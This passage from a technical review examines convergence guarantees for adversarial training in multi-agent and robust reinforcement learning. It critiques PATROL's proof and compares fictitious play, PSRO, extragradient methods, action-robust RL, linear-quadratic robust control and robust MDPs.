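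The score of 0.50 in the last column probably understates what the best attacker could achieve. The new attackers had fewer training steps than the victims and learned with the same algorithm that the victims had trained against, so they probably missed some weaknesses. If the two robots have identical bodies and mirrored starting positions, a full-control attacker can always score 0.5 on average by copying the victim's policy. If no attacker could score higher than that, 30 million steps would have produced a victim with no exploitable weakness.

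Averaging results over several runs can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would keep its best run. Liu and colleagues generally average over five runs. In the game You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues' best attacker did far better than Wu and colleagues' average attacker.

### Was this the first guarantee?

Liu and colleagues call their method "the first provably efficient defense algorithm" against adversarial policies. In the appendix, they claim more narrowly that, as far as they know, they are the first to prove that adversarial training converges when the attack comes through another agent's behaviour.

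A 2020 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues already covered full control. It showed that the slow player in a zero-sum Markov game approaches the best worst-case policy, but they presented it as a result about competitive learning and did not mention attacks. Liu and colleagues credit that work as an inspiration and correctly describe it as the special case ε = 1 of their own problem. Their problem is also a special case of the older one, because the averaged game makes every hijacking with a budget a zero-sum Markov game of the kind that the 2020 theorem covers. The newer theorem extends the range of attacks that the guarantee is known to cover, and most of the difficult steps in its proof come from the older one.

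They also say that the analysis of Algorithm 1 is new even for full control. It seems to be the first written proof for these games, but Daskalakis and colleagues had already remarked that their proof could be adapted to a gradient learner facing an exact best response. They also claim to cover discounted games without assuming that the game might stop at every step, which is a small advance because discounting and random stopping are interchangeable here.

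*PATROL*, a 2023 USENIX Security paper, made a rival claim to "the first provable defense" against adversarial policies in two-player competitive games. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PATROL's theory applies only to two-agent zero-sum games. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues does not cite PATROL.

However, an earlier version of their work predates PATROL. Liu, Chakraborty and Huang presented *Controllable Attack and Improved Adversarial Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* at a workshop of the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Its abstract already offers timescale separation as a provable defence and claims convergence to a Nash equilibrium. By 2024 the claim had become convergence to the most robust victim policy, which is more accurate because the theorem guarantees nothing about the attacker's policy.

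## Do other equilibrium-seeking methods give a guarantee?

There are other ways to stop two learners from circling besides making one learn much faster than the other. *PATROL* trains several policies for each player and has each policy practise against whichever opponent it currently does worst against. Wenbo Guo and Xian Wu, who co-wrote it, had led the 2021 papers on stronger adversarial policies and wanted a defence that would hold against any attacker.

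### How PATROL works

The trainer keeps K pairs of policies. Let V(π, α) be the first player's expected return, which the second player tries to lower. In each round, the trainer does the following for every pair (π, α):

1. Compare π's results against all K of the second player's policies, and find the one, α\_v, that holds π to the lowest return.
2. Compare α's results against all K of the first player's policies, and find the one, π\_u, that does best against α.
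3. Train π against α\_v and α against π\_u, using a set number of PPO updates.
4. Refit a neural network that estimates V from recorded games.

After the last round, the trainer plays all the policies against each other and keeps the strongest one for each player.

The method aims to close the gap

E = V(π\_u, α) − V(π, α\_v).

The gap is never negative, because π\_u does at least as well against α as π does, and α\_v harms π at least as much as α does. If the population contained every possible policy, E = 0 would mean that neither π nor α could gain by changing, so the pair would be a Nash equilibrium. Step 3 narrows the gap as long as π\_u and α\_v remain the strongest opponents, but other members of the population may be stronger after the update, so the gap can grow.

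Rock-paper-scissors shows why the idea is promising. If we replace PPO with plain gradient steps of size h, the earlier calculation of the players' distance from the equal mix becomes

|u′|² + |v′|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2hE + (a positive term of order h²).

The last term pushes the players outward, as before. The new term, −2hE, pulls them inward whenever the population contains a tougher opponent than the one each policy is paired with. With a single pair there is no such opponent, so E is always zero and the players spiral outward. The same happens with any number of pairs that all start identical.

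### A gap in the proof

Theorem 2 of *PATROL* states that, with a bounded step size, the trained pair (π\*, α\*) satisfies

V(π, α\*) − ε ≤ V(π\*, α\*) ≤ V(π\*, α) + ε

for all policies π and α, where ε is the error of the value network. This would be a very strong result. It would cover the final policies, without different learning speeds or known rules, even when V is neither convex nor concave. (It gives no rate.)

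The proof in the appendix tries to show that each update brings the pair closer to an equilibrium (π\*, α\*). For the first player, it relies on the inequality

⟨g, π − π\*⟩ ≤ V(π, α\_v) − V(π\*, α\_v),

where g is the gradient of V with respect to π. The paper derives this from an inequality about two successive policies in training. But π\* may be far from both of those policies, so the step doesn't follow. The inequality does hold if V is concave in the first player's policy, and the matching one for the second player holds if V is convex in the second player's. Multi-step games generally have neither property.

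The sumo wrestler is a counterexample. Suppose it always braces and α\_v always shoves. The slope of V with respect to the probability of bracing is then 9.97. The most robust policy braces half the time, so the left side of the inequality is 9.97 × 0.5 ≈ 4.99. The right side is 5.26 − 2.70 = 2.56, so the inequality fails.

As worded, the theorem cannot be true in general, because its only condition is that the estimated value be smooth. The function (x − y)² from the earlier discussion of min-max problems is smooth but has no equilibrium. Markov games do have equilibria, but that doesn't make the inequality hold.

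The end of the proof has a second gap. Once E reaches zero, the proof treats α\_v and π\_u as the worst opponents in the whole policy space, on the grounds that K is "reasonable large". It doesn't specify how large K must be, and no value of K would be enough by itself. If every policy in the population plays rock, E is zero for any K, yet a policy that plays paper beats them all. The experiments use K = 2, so E = 0 there would show only that two particular opponents can't exploit a policy.

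The proof also makes strong assumptions about the learning algorithms. It treats a run of PPO as one gradient step on the action probabilities, with a step size that must stay between two limits, but it doesn't show that any step size can satisfy both limits as the gap shrinks. For the value network, it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network can represent the target function, but not that training will find that network. The error bound covers only the pair of policies that generated the recorded games, but the proof applies it to all pairs.

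The remaining argument applies to games that are concave for one player and convex for the other, and it requires a population that always includes a nearly worst-case opponent. For robot games, PATROL is a heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

### What PATROL achieved in experiments

The first tests used matching pennies and six games in which each player picks a number, all toy games with known solutions. PATROL reached the listed equilibrium in all seven. The alternatives, fictitious play and three versions of self-play, settled down in at most 5 of 14 cases (one per player per game), and not always at the equilibrium.

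But one of the listed equilibria seems to be wrong. In that game, the first player picks x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2x³y², the second picks y to maximise it, and both numbers lie between −50 and 50. The listed solution is (6, 0), where the function equals −108. The first player could lower it to −147,500 by switching to x = −50. (6, 0) is therefore only a local solution, meaning that no small change helps either player. Unless the published range is a misprint, PATROL returned a point that the theorem should rule out.

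The main tests used the four MuJoCo games, a simulated Pong game and StarCraft II. Attackers trained with PPO, or with Wu and colleagues' method, won less often against PATROL's victims than against victims trained by self-play, although the difference was small in ant sumo. On average, these attackers did no better against PATROL's victims than the victims' own training partners did, as one would expect near an equilibrium. Against the self-play victims, the attackers did better than the training partners.

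The trainers also played their agents against publicly released ones. The table shows how often the public agents won, so lower numbers are better for the trained agents.

| Game | Against self-play's second player | Against PATROL's second player | Against self-play's first player | Against PATROL's first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 28% | 13% | 38% | 32% |
| Kick and Defend | 52% | 12% | 50% | 30% |
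| Humanoid sumo | 26% | 14% | 52% | 21% |
| Ant sumo | 25% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Pong | 54% | 48% | 52% | 47% |

These results measure strength against ordinary opponents, and PATROL did better in every case. Its advantage against a dedicated attacker could be smaller. In a version of You Shall Not Pass with extra rewards during the game, Guo and colleagues' 2021 attack won 71% of games against PATROL's first player and 77% against self-play's. It won 23% against PATROL's second player and 29% against self-play's.

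It is also unclear how much the population contributes. In the standard version of You Shall Not Pass, the first player trained by self-play won 18% of its games against the self-play opponent. PATROL's first player won 33% with one pair of policies, 42% with two and 44% with three. More than half of the improvement came with a single pair. E is zero by definition in that case, and the theory does not explain the gain. Training with two pairs took about 1.8 times as long as self-play, or 41.5 hours instead of 24 in this game.

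As the paper acknowledges, its guarantee, even if it holds, does not ensure any particular win rate. The worst case is whatever the equilibrium gives the player, which varies by game. According to the paper, the guarantee also does not extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker. Excluding Go looks unnecessary, since a Markov game can represent a turn as a state in which only one player's action matters. Poker is harder because the players can't see each other's cards.

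### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, one of the methods compared with PATROL in the toy games, has a sound convergence proof. George Brown introduced it in 1951 for matrix games, where each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum matrix game. The players learn at the same speed, but they must know the payoffs and see each other's moves.

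In rock-paper-scissors, if both players use fictitious play and start with rock, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this pattern. After 900 rounds, each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The exploitability of this average is 20/900, or about 0.022, and after 90,000 rounds it is about 0.0022. Each player's current policy is always a single move, repeated for longer and longer stretches, so its exploitability remains 1.

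The average's exploitability here falls in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds in all zero-sum matrix games. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found games with n moves where the rate is t^(−1/n), but their result requires an adversary to break ties between equally good moves. Wang found a ten-move game that needs no adversary, because no ties occur after the first round, and its rate is t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and each stretch undoes progress made in the other copies.

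*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) proved that no fixed negative power of t bounds the error in every game. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which the error shrinks at the rate t^(−1/k). A computer has checked the proof of this construction in Lean. With 76 moves, the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/8), so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 100 million times as many rounds. The games are specially built, and researchers have proved the faster rate for some simpler families, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors.

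*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that the error falls in proportion to 1/t if the players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. It also describes variants where players anticipate the opponent's next move.

Robinson's theorem still applies to multi-step games if every deterministic policy counts as a single move, but a game with ten states and two actions per state then has 1,024 moves for each player. The general upper bound on the error, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for players with m and n moves, becomes t^(−1/2046), which shrinks too slowly to be useful. Deploying the average is also difficult. Averaging the action probabilities can produce a bad policy, as in the guessing game, and an attacker with a memory can exploit a random draw from the old policies.

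### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) also build up a collection of best responses, but they weight the old policies more carefully than fictitious play does. The trainer starts with one policy for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game given by this table.
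3. Train a best response to each player's equilibrium mixture, and add both new policies to the collections.
4. Stop when neither new policy does better than the existing ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, they first learn the best response, paper. When the collections contain rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so both players learn scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and training stops because no response can gain anything. The mixture's exploitability is 1 until the third move is added and then drops to 0, so progress may not be visible before the end.

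If the game has finitely many deterministic policies and the best responses are exact, the process must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy. When it stops, no permitted policy can beat the equilibrium mixture. PATROL's proof assumes that its population already includes the most damaging opponent possible, whereas PSRO searches for a more damaging opponent and adds it.

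PSRO can require a great deal of computation. Each round requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem for each player, and the payoff table has n² entries when each collection contains n policies. In the worst case, the collections must include every deterministic policy, and a game with 100 states and two actions per state has about 10³⁰ of them. In practice, the trainer stops when its learning algorithm fails to find a better response, though the algorithm may have missed one. The defender also ends up with a mixture of policies, which has the same weakness against attackers with memory. PSRO does not need different learning speeds, known rules or a record of the opponent's actions, as long as the trainer can run the policies against each other.

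### Guarantees for the final policy

A defender usually deploys a single policy, so a guarantee for the final policy from training would be simplest. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence. One way to get it is to make each player look ahead, as in the extragradient method. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, then return to where they started and apply those gradients.

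In rock-paper-scissors with step size h, the look-ahead changes the updates to

u′ = (1 − 3h²)u + hPv and v′ = (1 − 3h²)v + hPu.

The squared distance |u|² + |v|² then changes by a factor of 1 − 3h² + 9h⁴ per step, which is below 1 for small h. At h = 0.1, the players halve their distance from the equal mix in 47 steps, the same number that plain simultaneous steps take to double it.

Optimistic gradient methods get a similar effect by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that, for problems that are convex for one player and concave for the other, the error of the final policies falls in proportion to T^(−1/2) after T steps. Both players can use the same step size, but they need exact gradients.

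A similar result is harder to prove for Markov games. The usual proof for extragradient requires that, from any starting point, the players' combined gradients never point away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues constructed a game with one state and two actions per player that violates this condition. From some policies, a small gradient step takes the players further from the only equilibrium. Extragradient still converged when they started it from such a policy, but in 2020 they left open whether it always does.

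Later researchers got guarantees by changing the algorithm. Wei and colleagues got one in 2021 with an optimistic method for players that learn from their own rewards. That method requires the players to coordinate their updates and to know some facts about the game in advance, such as how long play can take to return to a state (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*).

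#### Paying players to act randomly

The bonus for randomness used by Zeng and colleagues also stops the cycling. Near the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors, a bonus with weight τ multiplies each player's deviation by 1 − 3hτ per step. If τ = h, this has the same effect as extragradient's look-ahead. But in most games the bonus also moves the equilibrium towards more random play, so Zeng and colleagues reduce its weight in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of updates.

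The method needs exact gradients, a constant step size for the attacker, and a step size for the victim that shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/3). In a test with two states and two actions per player, the policies oscillated at first and then converged smoothly after about 10,000 updates. Without the bonus, the final policy did not converge, though the average did.

The theorem has one more condition, which Zeng and colleagues call restrictive. At the equilibrium of the game with the bonus, every action in every state must have a probability above some fixed minimum, however small the bonus becomes. The wrestler meets this condition against a fully controlled opponent, where its best policy is the equal mix. It fails the condition against a hijacker with a budget of 0.3, because its best policy there is always to brace. Liu and colleagues' proposed extension to the final policy therefore doesn't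 cover that case with the theorem as it stands.

The limitation may come from the proof rather than the method, because the method also converged when Zeng and colleagues tried it on a game with a deterministic equilibrium. Such games can be easier for ordinary gradient methods. Giannou and colleagues prove that if training starts near a deterministic equilibrium, a slightly modified policy gradient method typically reaches it exactly in a finite number of episodes, with high probability.

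#### Learning without seeing the opponent's actions

Cai, Wei and colleagues proved the first last-iterate rates for players with bandit feedback, where each player sees only the payoff of the action it took. Their players do not see each other's actions either. The error falls in proportion to t^(−1/8) in matrix games, and just slower than t^(−1/9) in Markov games where play keeps returning to every state.

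For Markov games without that condition, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker result. It bounds the average error only in the states training visits, and it assumes that both players will play perfectly from the next step on. The result offers a victim little protection, because a new attacker may lead the victim into states it rarely saw in training.

Zhang's faster bound amounts to a rate of t^(−1/4) under the same condition on returning to states. Each state has a small matrix game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate of future rewards. The policies can't keep up if these estimates change too quickly, but learning takes much longer if the estimates change slowly. Zhang's algorithm therefore keeps two sets of estimates. One is a quickly updated average of the observed results. The other defines the matrix games and moves towards the first in small, limited steps, only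 after play has visited every state.

Ignoring all other factors, the new rate reduces the number of steps for an accuracy of 0.1 from more than 10⁹ to 10⁴. But with two actions per player and γ = 0.9, those factors raise the bound above 10¹⁵ steps.

| Method | Different learning speeds? | What the players learn from | Policies covered | Error after t rounds or updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, matrix games | No | Payoffs and the opponent's past moves | Average | No fixed power of t for all games |
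| Extragradient and optimistic methods, convex-concave problems | No | Exact gradients | Final | t^(−1/2) |
| Wei and colleagues | No, but coordinated updates | Own actions and rewards, some advance knowledge | Final | t^(−1/8) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Exact gradients | Final | t^(−1/3) |
| Cai and colleagues, Markov games | No | Own actions and rewards | Current | About t^(−1/9) |
| Zhang | No | Own actions and rewards | Current | t^(−1/4) |

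The t^(−1/4) rate may be close to the best possible for players that can't see each other's actions, since Zhang cites a 2025 lower bound with the same exponent for matrix games. Players that can see each other's actions can learn faster, at least in matrix games. In adversarial training, one trainer runs both the victim and the attacker and can record every action, so it doesn't need to use a method limited to the slower rate.

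## What is proved when the attacker disturbs actions or forces?

Most of the guarantees so far are for games with finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and the forces an attacker can apply to its body vary continuously. When Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots against such forces in 2017, they had no proof that the training would converge. Researchers later proved convergence for simpler versions of the problem.

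### Training against pushes

Pinto and colleagues train the robot and the attacker in turns, each for a set number of updates. Their method is to repeat this "until convergence", but they ran 500 iterations for most tasks. The trainer sets the attacker's maximum force.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a moving cart, with 50 policies trained per task from different random starts. The attackers learned sensible tactics. For example, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the attacker pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep it balanced. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could slow down.

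The robots trained this way coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with a new attacker trained against the finished policy. In tests without an attacker, the best walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained normally, and the best half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) scored 5,444, compared with 5,093. The best hopper and swimmer scored about 1% lower than the best ones trained normally.

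None of this shows that the training loop reaches an equilibrium, which was its stated goal. In rock-paper-scissors, players who take turns training to a best response end up cycling, and Pinto and colleagues give no argument that robot games are different. The new attackers also resembled the ones the robots had trained against, so the test may have missed other weaknesses.

### When the attacker changes the action

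Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, wanted a version with theoretical support. Their attacker interferes with the agent's own actions in one of two ways:

- With probability α, the attacker's action replaces the agent's. This resembles a sudden push.
- The robot always carries out a blend of the two actions, (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b the attacker's. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

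The first kind has a helpful structure. At any step only one player's action takes effect, so the expected reward is (1 − α)r(s, a) + αr(s, b), and the probabilities of the next state split in the same way. If v(s′) is the value of the next state, the value of the current state is

(1 − α) · max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ\_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] + α · min over b of [r(s, b) + γ Σ\_s′ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′)].

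The agent's best action in the first bracket does not depend on what the attacker does in the second. Suppose the sumo wrestler's opponent always shoves, and the attacker sometimes picks the wrestler's move. The attacker will make the wrestler sidestep, and the wrestler should brace whenever it has control, so neither has any reason to randomise. But an attacker that controls the opponent can make the outcome depend on both moves together, which is why the wrestler needed a random policy against a fully hijacked opponent.

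Tessler and colleagues solve the game by policy iteration:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and compute the agent's best response.
2. Find the action in each state that would hurt the agent most, given the current values.
3. Move the attacker's policy a fraction η of the way towards those actions, and repeat.

They prove that each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 rounds if the attacker switches completely (η = 1), and every 693 rounds if η = 0.1. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem for the agent.

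Here the agent plays a best response, while the attacker may change slowly. This is safe because the agent's best action depends on the attacker only through the values of future states, so once those values are nearly right, the agent's policy is nearly as robust as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the same arrangement would leave the agent switching between moves forever. The proof also holds if the players swap roles.

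Blending the actions removes this structure. Suppose both players pick numbers between −1 and 1, the robot carries out the average, and the agent's reward is the square of that average. If the agent always picks the same number, the attacker can pick its negative and hold the reward to 0. An agent that picks −1 or 1 at random gets at least 0.25 on average. So the best policy is random, and step 2 becomes a small two-player game in each state instead of a search for one bad action. Tessler and colleagues note that a similar convergence result is possible if the trainer solves those games exactly, but the simpler scheme above has no guarantee.

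The proofs assume finitely many states and exact computation. For simulated robots, the researchers used neural networks and typically gave the agent several gradient steps for each attacker step, a version they call a heuristic. It beat ordinary training in most tasks, even without disturbances, but replacing actions did worse on the pole-balancing task. Giving the attacker more updates than the agent also hurt performance, although in theory the order should not matter when the attacker replaces actions. The agent received fewer updates in that test, which may explain the result. The main tests used random disturbances and changed masses, so they do not measure the worst case.

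A more recent method avoids training an attacker at all. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the attacker add a disturbance δ of limited size to each action. They build the worst disturbance into the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future return:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[min over δ of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)]].

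Here a′ is the agent's next action. The trainer computes Q for the current policy, changes the policy to maximise the worst case under Q, and repeats. Nie and colleagues prove that the worst-case value never falls between rounds and that the exact method converges to the most robust policy. This adds theory for additive disturbances, though the method closely resembles the one above with the roles swapped. With finitely many states, Tessler and colleagues' more general theorem for zero-sum games should therefore also give a convergence rate for this method, with the error shrinking by a factor of γ per round.

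The theorem does not cover the versions for neural networks. They search for the worst δ by gradient descent, which may miss it, and they mix ordinary performance into the objective. One of them also trains a deterministic policy, even though the best defence against added disturbances may be random.

### A system simple enough to solve

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested Pinto and colleagues' training scheme on linear-quadratic systems, a basic model in control theory. The state x changes according to

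x\_{t+1} = Ax\_t + Bu\_t + Cw\_t,

where u is the agent's control and w is the attacker's disturbance. The agent wants to minimise, and the attacker to maximise, the total over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀR\_u u − wᵀR\_w w.

The agent incurs a penalty for letting the state deviate from zero and for using force. The attacker incurs a penalty for using its own force, and that penalty counts as a gain for the agent.

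Both players can reach the equilibrium with linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find K and L. In the paper's main example every quantity is a single number: A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, R\_u = 1 and R\_w = 2.0736. The state is then multiplied at each step by

m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1, and the total cost from a starting state x₀ is then

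x₀² · (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)/(1 − m²).

With no control and no attacker, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The equilibrium is at about K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

#### Two ways to lose control

Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no attacker. Then m = 0.63, so the state shrinks quickly and the controller looks safe. The attacker then trains while K stays fixed. As L rises, m increases and reaches 1 at L = 2.47. The numerator of the cost fraction is still about 9.5 there, while the denominator goes to zero, so the cost goes to infinity. The attacker therefore has no best response. Following its gradient makes the system unstable, and Zhang and colleagues saw this happen even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

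Starting with K = −6.6 avoids this problem. The attacker now has a best response, L = −2.56, which gives m = −0.65. But suppose the agent then trains for a long time against this fixed attacker. At each step, the attacker's force subtracts about 13.6x² from the agent's total cost, while the agent's own cost adds (1 + K²)x². Once K rises above −3.55, the total is negative at every step, and a larger state makes it more negative. The agent therefore keeps raising K until m reaches 1 at K = −2.92 and the system becomes unstable.

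The agent has learned to let the system become unstable because the fixed attacker bears the penalty. Training would lead the attacker to stop pushing, but it cannot change until its next turn. Small steps do not help, because the problem is how far the agent's policy moves in total before the attacker responds.

This second failure depends on penalizing the attacker for the force it uses. Pinto and colleagues limit the attacker's maximum force instead, so their robots may not have had this problem. The example still shows that training the agent and the attacker in turns can fail, even in a system with one state variable and exact gradients.

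#### Keeping the controller stable

The remedy is a stronger condition on the starting controller, together with a more careful training schedule. A controller is robustly stable if it stabilises the system by itself and if, starting from rest, no disturbance can cost the agent as much as it costs the attacker. For a system with one state variable, this means

|C| · √(Q + R\_u K²)/√R\_w < 1 − |A − BK|.

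The condition fails at K = −4.6, where the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.37, but holds at K = −6.6, where they are 0.70 and 0.73. Any K between about −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the system when there is no attacker, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stable.

The training algorithm then has two loops:

1. Start with a robustly stable K.
2. Hold K fixed and train the attacker to its best response L(K).
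3. Hold the attacker fixed and update the agent once, by K ← K − η ∇\_K C(K, L(K)) Σ⁻¹, where C(K, L) is the expected total cost.
4. Return to step 2.

The matrix Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over time. Dividing the ordinary gradient by Σ gives the natural gradient, which corrects for how large the state has been in each direction.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if η is below a bound set by the starting controller, K stays robustly stable after every update and converges to its equilibrium value at a rate of O(1/N) after N updates. The attacker's training in step 2 converges faster, with its error shrinking by a constant factor per update. Pairing a slow agent with a best-responding attacker also worked in rock-paper-scissors. In the example, the largest permitted η is about 0.018, and the first three updates at that step size move K from −6.6 to −5.78, then to −5.66, then to −5.59.

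The guarantee applies to the final controller rather than an average over training. Although the equilibrium attacker is linear, the equilibrium controller also has the best worst-case performance against nonlinear disturbances. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a fully trained attacker in every round. It also requires starting states that vary in every direction, much as the theorems for finite games require them to cover the relevant states.

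The table below gives costs for the example, in units of x₀². The worst case includes the credit the agent gets for the attacker's force.

| Controller | Cost with no attacker | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| K = −4.6 | 36.7 | Unlimited |
| K = −5.20, best with no attacker | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| K = −5.50, equilibrium | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| K = −6.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

In this example, robustness raises the objective being minimized by about 2% when nobody attacks. The controller that is optimal without an attacker is also robustly stable, so it would be a valid starting point, but this may not be true of other systems.

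If the trainer has only a stable controller, Zhang and colleagues suggest first adjusting K to reduce the system's H∞ norm, which measures how much the system amplifies the worst disturbance. With suitable scaling, a norm below 1 is equivalent to robust stability. Starting from K = −4.6, where the norm is 1.33, the adjustment brought K into the safe range, and ordinary alternating updates then converged. They had no proof that the adjustment always works.

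Simpler schedules also usually reached the equilibrium from a robustly stable K, whether the players alternated single updates or updated simultaneously with equal step sizes. This is probably because each player's objective includes a quadratic penalty on its own force, which pulls both players towards the equilibrium, an effect missing from the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. But some schedules with several attacker updates per round failed even from a robustly stable start, and convergence of the simpler schedules remained unproved.

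*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extends the stability requirement to neural-network controllers. The researchers observe that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful attacker is easier to learn than a good controller. Their method constrains both players during training so that the effect of a disturbance stays within a set multiple of the disturbance's size. A controller trained this way in simulation flew a real quadcopter and outperformed a standard PID controller, which corrects errors using their present size, accumulated total and rate of change. Stability during training keeps the learning problem meaningful, but it does not by itself imply convergence to the most robust policy.

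### Choosing the dynamics from a set

Robust Markov decision processes describe a more general attacker, who picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. Tessler and colleagues show that an attacker who replaces the agent's action with probability α is a special case.

The difficulty depends on how freely the attacker can choose. In an sa-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every combination of state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state but cannot adapt its choice to the action the agent draws. In a non-rectangular set, choices in different states are linked. For example, if a floor's friction is unknown but uniform, the attacker must choose one friction coefficient for all states.

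Giving the attacker more freedom makes the problem easier to solve. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the agent can work backwards from the values of future states, much as in Shapley's method, when the attacker's set of options is convex and rectangular, meaning that its choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. When choices are linked across states, the general problem is NP-hard. For this case, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) offers a slow method that finds the true worst case and a fast one whose error grows with the strength of the links.

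Pinto and colleagues' idea of treating friction as an extra force therefore has a theoretical advantage, because a force that can change at every step lets the attacker choose separately in each state. But it makes the robot more cautious, because the robot prepares for combinations of forces that no single friction coefficient could produce.

#### When policy gradient works

Wang, Ho and Petrik proposed another double-loop method in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022). The inner loop approximates the worst permitted dynamics to a tolerance that tightens over time, and the outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy. They claimed that this finds the most robust policy for any compact set of dynamics, including non-rectangular sets, as long as the inner loop is accurate enough.

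Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the claim is false in general. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always choosing the first action and 0.505 for always choosing the second. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient training that starts there stays nearby.

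A game with these numbers could work as follows. The agent pays 1 whenever it leaves a costly state, and usually starts in state 1 or state 2. Under the first model:

- In state 1, the first action stays put and the second leads to the costly state.
- In state 2, the first action leads to state 1 and the second stays put.
- The costly state leads to state 2.

The second model swaps states 1 and 2. An agent that always takes the first action may start in the costly state but never enters it, while one that always takes the second action enters it at most once. But if the second agent occasionally tries the first action, then in one of the models that action will move it from a safe state to one where its usual action leads to the costly state. The agent has to change its policy a lot in both states before the worst case improves.

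Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard for a finite list of models, even though the gradients are easy to compute. They show that the worst-case cost regains gradient dominance if each policy has a unique worst-case transition model, or if the worst case can be written as a value for each state and action.

| What the attacker chooses | Does the worst-case cost have gradient dominance? |
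|---|---|
| Transitions, separately for each state and action | Yes |
| Costs only, with known transitions | Yes |
| Transitions, with a regularising term that makes the worst model unique | Yes |
| Transitions, separately for each state but not each action | Listed as an open problem |
| One complete model from a finite list | Not in general |
| Separate transitions for each state and action, plus one cost function from a finite list | Not with a polynomial constant, unless P = NP |

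If the property holds and every state can start an episode, training with exact gradients needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ updates to reach accuracy ε. This is the same rate as for a slow victim facing a best-responding attacker. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) proves a faster rate of ε⁻¹ for certain sets of uncertain rewards, because the worst-case return is then smooth.

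The answer to the open case seems to be yes. If several models are tied as the worst for the current policy, we can average them state by state, weighting each model by the time the agent spends in that state under that model. The averaged model is also permitted if the attacker chooses separately in each state and may randomise. It is just as bad for the agent, and its gradient is the average of the tied models' gradients. If those gradients cancelled at a bad policy, the averaged model would be an ordinary decision process with a vanishing gradient there, which gradient dominance rules out. The argument fails for the counterexample because its attacker cannot use one model in state 1 and the other in state 2.

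This agrees with the 2020 convergence theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues. An attacker in a Markov game moves in each state without seeing the victim's simultaneous action, so it faces this kind of set, and the counterexample does not apply to their proof.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the double-loop method to systems that change continuously in time, and derives a sample requirement of about ε⁻² for the final policy.

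### Methods that steady the training

Two other recent methods keep Pinto and colleagues' neural-network setting and are designed to make training less erratic. Both build on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy.

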